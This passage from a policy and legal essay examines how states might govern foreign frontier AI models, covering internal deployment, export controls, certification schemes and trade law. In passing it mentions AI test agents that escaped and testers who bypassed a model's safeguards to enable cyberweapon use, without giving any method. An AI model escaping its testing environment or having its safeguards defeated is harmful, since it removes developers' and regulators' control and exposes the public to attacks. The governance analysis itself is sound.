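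An importing state could also examine how a model was trained when its developer applies for approval. It might refuse a model whose developer had hidden an escape or ignored basic security, much as the FDA refuses medicine from a badly run factory. This gives developers a reason to take care only if they plan to sell there, and it can't undo harm to people who never used the model.

Some models may never come up for approval because the developer keeps them for its own work. Researchers call this *internal deployment*. It is often a stage before release, and OpenAI had GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before releasing it to the public. Researchers worry most about the use of internal models for AI research, in which a model helps to design and train its successors. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act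 covers any of this.

The arguments for coverage begin with the Act's definitions. The Act covers an AI system when a provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". A laboratory in Paris that gives its engineers a new coding agent fits that wording fairly well. The Act also covers organisations in the Union that use AI systems.

Opponents rely on two exclusions in Article 2. One covers work before a product goes on the market, and lawyers have also raised it over escaped test agents. The other covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The research exclusion seems a poor fit for a company that uses a model to build its next commercial product, since science is hardly the sole purpose. The pre-market exclusion is a stronger argument while the developer is still testing the model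 than once hundreds of employees rely on it every day.

Recital 97 of the Act supports the opponents' case on models, as distinct from systems. Under the recital, the duties should not apply to a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exception is narrower than it looks, because a model that writes most of the code for a company's paid chatbot is arguably essential to that service, and one used to open strangers' medical files would certainly affect their rights. As Pistillo notes, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so developers that sign it have to consider that ability in the models they sell.

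Most of these arguments fail for a foreign developer because its internal use takes place outside the Union. A laboratory that uses its model only in San Francisco has not put it into service for its own use in the Union or supplied it to anyone there. The Act's rule on output used in the Union might cover an internal system that wrote software for Europeans, but not the model inside that system. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and the laboratory is physically within reach of state officials.

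## Control by the state of origin, recognition between states and trade law

A state of origin has powers over a developer that an importing state cannot use abroad. California, for example, can send officials with a warrant into a laboratory in San Francisco, question the engineers there and collect a fine from the laboratory's bank account. A state of origin can also act before anything goes wrong, by requiring a permit for a large training run, putting inspectors in the data centre and ordering the run to stop.

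Developers sometimes train outside their home country, so the states that host the data centres and control the supply of chips also have some of this power. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) describes an American rule of 16 November meant to stop Chinese companies from training on advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The exemption might therefore cover Alibaba, an online retailer, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, both of which the Financial Times had reported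 were training in South-East Asia.

An importing state can ask the state of origin to supervise training, accept that state's checks in place of its own, or make market access depend on those checks. These options help only if the state of origin is trying to protect people abroad. Two measures from 2026, one American and one Chinese, had other aims.

### The American order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer the models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. LBC reported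 that it also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

The government did not publish the letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), so outsiders have had to infer its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control technology as well as goods. Under their *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without consulting the public.

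Rozenshtein considers this plausible for the weights, which are technology that someone could send abroad. But a customer in Paris who uses Fable receives only answers. The regulations might cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon, though it is much less clear that they cover ordinary remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access because the controls had not traditionally applied to it.

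An earlier American rule, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export closed weights trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but it left out open-weight models, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained at the time. The Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it only on 16 November 2026. Rozenshtein writes, incorrectly, that President Trump rescinded it as soon as he returned to office.

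The June order lasted less than three weeks. The department first allowed release to certain trusted partners and had reversed the ban by 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that, in the meantime, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to the models without warning or contractual remedy. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* how Zhipu, a competitor, released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. Zhipu must have trained the model well before then, so the order could have affected only the timing and marketing of the release.

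OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. At the US government's request, it released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it got approval for a wide launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Customers in Europe and Asia waited twelve days for an American decision in which their own governments had no part.

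The order gave those governments no safety assurance either. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said testers had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. A British regulator had no test results to help it judge who was right. If Sacks was right, an American criminal could have used the same flaw against a British hospital, and the order itself did not stop Americans from using the model. When the department lifted the ban, it did not have to explain to foreign users what had changed.

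### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six proposed bans and 17 licence requirements. One of these requirements covers the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three tests:

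- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it is among the world's top ten on a public ranking, which may measure performance, use, safety or training efficiency.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model had passed the first test by 20 October. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The third test is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is far too small for the first two tests but might pass the third through its popularity on OpenRouter.

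A separate entry requires a licence for models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could harm China's security or economy if leaked. Models are exempt if such data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets further conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) merges the two entries into one rule for models that were trained on important data and also meet the size or ranking test. The law firms treat the entries as alternatives, and on that reading the draft covers considerably more models.

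The draft has large exemptions. It does not cover technology that is already public, for instance because the developer has published the weights. A first open release could get an automatic licence, which the commerce ministry says would let the export go ahead almost as soon as the company declares it. In answers reprinted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, the ministry also says that offering a restricted model to foreigners through an API, app or website is not an export. Installing it on servers abroad is an export, though a Chinese company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

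This is nearly the opposite of what an importing state would want. A Chinese developer would need an export licence to let a German cloud company run its closed model in Frankfurt, where German officials have the most control over it, but not to serve Germans from Hangzhou.

The comment period ended on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal. But one part has applied since 16 October. Until the new catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad or license it to a foreign user. State media reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences, so registration had not yet stopped Chinese developers from releasing open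 models. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

Companies must also register a change of ownership to a foreign buyer. A state of origin can exert control even after a developer has left. Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta, and Chinese officials had the deal reversed.

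The commerce ministry presents the controls as a way to keep AI safe and under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. This claim has some merit, because one of the proposed bans covers AI that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and keeping such tools in China might spare other countries some attacks. But the draft doesn't require developers to test their models for the benefit of foreign users. It controls models partly because they are large or successful, and so worth protecting, and a smaller model could leave China without any safety check.

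| | American order, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Two, from one company | Any that meets one of several tests |
| Use from abroad through an API | Stopped | Exempt |
| Weights on a foreign company's servers | Licence required | Licence required |
| Published weights | Not relevant, since Anthropic keeps its weights private | Exempt once public |
| Status | Reversed by 1 July | Proposal, with registration already in force |
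| Safety findings for importing states | None required | None required |

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models and keep open-weight models as a hedge. That hedge now depends partly on the Chinese government. Indian businesses that use DeepSeek or Qwen can keep the versions they have, but Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that future releases are uncertain. Guaranteed access also would not help a government find out whether a model is safe.

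### Certifying whole states

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a way to make states of origin supervise their developers for everyone's benefit in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Under their plan of *jurisdictional certification*, an international body would certify states instead of companies or models:

1. States found an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
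2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator licenses and inspects developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the state's laws and enforcement meet the standards, and certifies the state if they do.
4. Certified states refuse imports of goods whose supply chains depend on AI from uncertified states.
5. They can also refuse to export inputs such as advanced chips to uncertified states. The organisation could make both the import and export rules a condition of certification.

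A laboratory in Toronto would then deal only with Canadian inspectors, who can visit it at any time. The Portuguese government wouldn't have to inspect the laboratory because the organisation would already have checked the inspectors. If Canada let its enforcement lapse, it could lose its certificate, and every Canadian company that exports products made with Canadian AI would have a reason to complain to its government.

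Aviation already works a little like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately makes a similar assessment. In January 2014 the FAA downgraded India, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and got its rating back in April 2015.

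The import ban is the hardest part to copy. An aircraft from India is easy to recognise, but inspecting a car doesn't reveal whether a model from an uncertified country helped to design it. The order to remove DeepSeek from American agencies has the same difficulty. Open weights make the problem worse because a factory can download a model. A workable ban would probably cover only products that contain or call a model.

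### Recognising another state's approval

More modestly, two states can accept each other's decisions about particular products. When Airbus designs a new aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines it first. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the FAA then *validates* the European certificate, issuing its own after a shorter review that focuses on novel features and differences between the two sets of rules.

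| | Jurisdictional certification | Mutual recognition of aircraft certificates |
|---|---|---|
| What the checkers examine | A state's laws and regulator | A design, after a check that the other regulator is competent |
| Who decides | An international body | Each importing state |
| If supervision is poor | Members refuse the state's AI products | The importing state examines more for itself |
| Main weakness | Members may not dare to exclude a powerful state | One regulator's mistake can spread to the others |

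The Boeing 737 MAX showed that weakness in mutual recognition. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and other regulators had largely relied on the FAA. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, China and then Europe grounded the aircraft before the United States did. EASA let it fly again about two months after the FAA, once it had finished its own review. It could do this because it still had its own engineers and the power to disagree under mutual recognition. An importing state that recognised foreign model approvals would also need the power to disagree and its own technical staff, including testers who could check a few results.

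**The United States and the EU.** Jurisdictional certification would soon prove difficult between the United States and the EU. Europe could show inspectors the AI Act and a small enforcement office. The United States could show three state laws, an executive order that disclaims any mandatory federal licence, and a voluntary framework that the administration reportedly finished in August 2026 but kept secret. An honest organisation would struggle to certify the United States. If it refused, the EU would have to reject products that depend on American AI, seriously harming its own businesses, so EU members would be under great pressure to certify the United States anyway.

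That kind of indulgence has a precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for Trager and colleagues' proposal, keeps a grey list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. In 2016 it found that the United States did not comply with its standard on identifying companies' real owners, but it has never put the United States on the list. Courts can be less accommodating. EU law lets the Commission declare that a foreign country protects personal data adequately, a kind of certificate for a state. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two such decisions for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, because of American surveillance.

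Mutual recognition fits the United States and the EU better, although neither has a public model approval that the other could recognise. They could start by recognising each other's test reports and audits, but even this could take many years. For medicines, they agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's factory inspections, and the American regulator did not recognise the inspectors of every EU country until July 2019.

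**The United States and China** would each have to let an international body judge how they supervise their most valuable companies, and each could suspect the other of hiding its best models. China's current tests would do little to reassure Washington about cyberattacks. Certification would also require far more trust than a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and the channel the two governments planned was still not operating in mid-November 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*.

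Rivals can still recognise each other's technical work. The United States and China have had an aviation safety agreement since 2005, and in 2017 they set out procedures for accepting each other's aircraft approvals. But three years after China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, neither the FAA nor EASA had certified it. For AI, the two governments could agree on a method for testing published weights, because each could rerun the other's tests without visiting a laboratory. However, they need each other's cooperation least for this kind of testing. Only China can investigate whether a Chinese laboratory properly guards an unreleased model, and the United States would have to trust its findings.

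### Equal treatment under trade law

Trade law affects whether a state can refuse a foreign model. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbid a member to treat one member's products worse than another's (*most-favoured-nation treatment*) or to treat foreign products worse than similar domestic ones (*national treatment*). For services, national treatment applies only in sectors where the member has promised it. Access to a model through an API is probably a computer service. Nobody has settled whether downloaded weights are a good, a service or neither.

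Bans on a foreign online service can break these rules. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body considered American laws that stopped Antiguan companies from taking bets online. It held that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had promised to open. It accepted that the laws protected public morals, but the defence failed because American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A state that banned foreign AI services as dangerous while letting its own companies sell equally dangerous ones would have the same problem.

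The WTO's services agreement also requires a member that recognises one country's standards or licences to give other interested members a fair chance to negotiate comparable recognition. The EU and the United States could accept each other's model tests, but should be ready to consider an application from Korea or China.

### The shrimp–turtle dispute

A licensing law that covers training regulates how a product was made, and trade lawyers have argued for decades over whether a state may do that. In the leading case, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a 1989 American law that barred imports of shrimp caught in ways that drown sea turtles. They complained that the United States was dictating how their fishermen worked.

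In 1998 the Appellate Body held that such a law could qualify for the exception for protecting exhaustible natural resources. But the United States lost because of how it applied the law. It demanded essentially the same rules as its own from every country, negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used a proper turtle escape hatch. The United States then began to accept different programmes that worked equally well, and shrimp from individual boats that used the hatch. Malaysia challenged the revised system and lost in 2001.

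The ruling poses a problem for jurisdictional certification. Refusing a careful developer's products only because its government is uncertified repeats the mistake of refusing shrimp from careful boats because their country was uncertified. Member states in the scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues could reduce the legal risk by letting such a developer prove its own compliance. But this would weaken its government's incentive to join, since the country's best companies could sell to member states anyway.

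Some training rules are also easier to defend than others. A duty to exclude pathogen-making instructions from the training data resembles an ordinary product standard, because it can change what the finished model can do. A duty to guard the training cluster against thieves does not change the model, so the importing state would have to justify it by showing that a theft abroad could endanger its own people. That seems arguable for a model that can break into networks anywhere.

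### Source code clauses

Several trade agreements stop governments from demanding source code as a condition of import or sale. The clause in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada covers software and the algorithms expressed in its code, but lets regulators demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection. Mexico could probably ask to see an American developer's training code after an incident, but requiring it from every applicant could breach the clause. The clause may not last, because a Shenzhen government trade bulletin of July 2026 lists an American announcement of withdrawal from the agreement. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice.

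The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a similar clause for mass-market software, but neither the United States nor China belongs to it, so it doesn't protect DeepSeek or OpenAI. Weights are also probably not source code in the usual sense, since no programmer wrote them. An importing state could avoid most of the difficulty by asking for test access and inspecting the training code only when it has a particular reason.

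### Approval for everyone and a ban on one country

Suppose a country requires every frontier model, whoever built it, to pass the same cyber tests and to come from a developer that admits inspectors. The tests should be fairly safe under trade law if they are no stricter than necessary. The inspection requirement would be easier to challenge. Chinese law requires developers to get official permission before handing over their data, so China could argue that the requirement keeps its companies out in practice. Given the ruling in the shrimp case, the country would be wise to accept other convincing evidence, such as an inspection by a neutral third state.

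A ban on every Chinese model would discriminate openly. If the country approved an American model with worse test results, it would struggle to defend the ban under the ordinary safety exceptions and would have to rely on national security. WTO members may act as they consider necessary to protect essential security interests in an "emergency in international relations", and the United States says that each member may judge this for itself. Panels have disagreed with that view since a 2019 case about Russia's limits on goods in transit from Ukraine. Russia won that case because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency. In 2022 a panel rejected an American defence of rules that made Hong Kong's goods carry the label "China", because relations over Hong Kong, though tense, were not bad enough to count as an emergency.

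The United States appealed, and the case stopped because the Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019. A Chinese complaint about an American ban on DeepSeek could end the same way. A European ban would be riskier, because the EU and China have both joined an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals between its members. Bans on government use are safer than either, because the WTO's main rules on equal treatment exempt government purchasing and China hasn't joined the separate agreement that would give its suppliers a right to compete for foreign government contracts.
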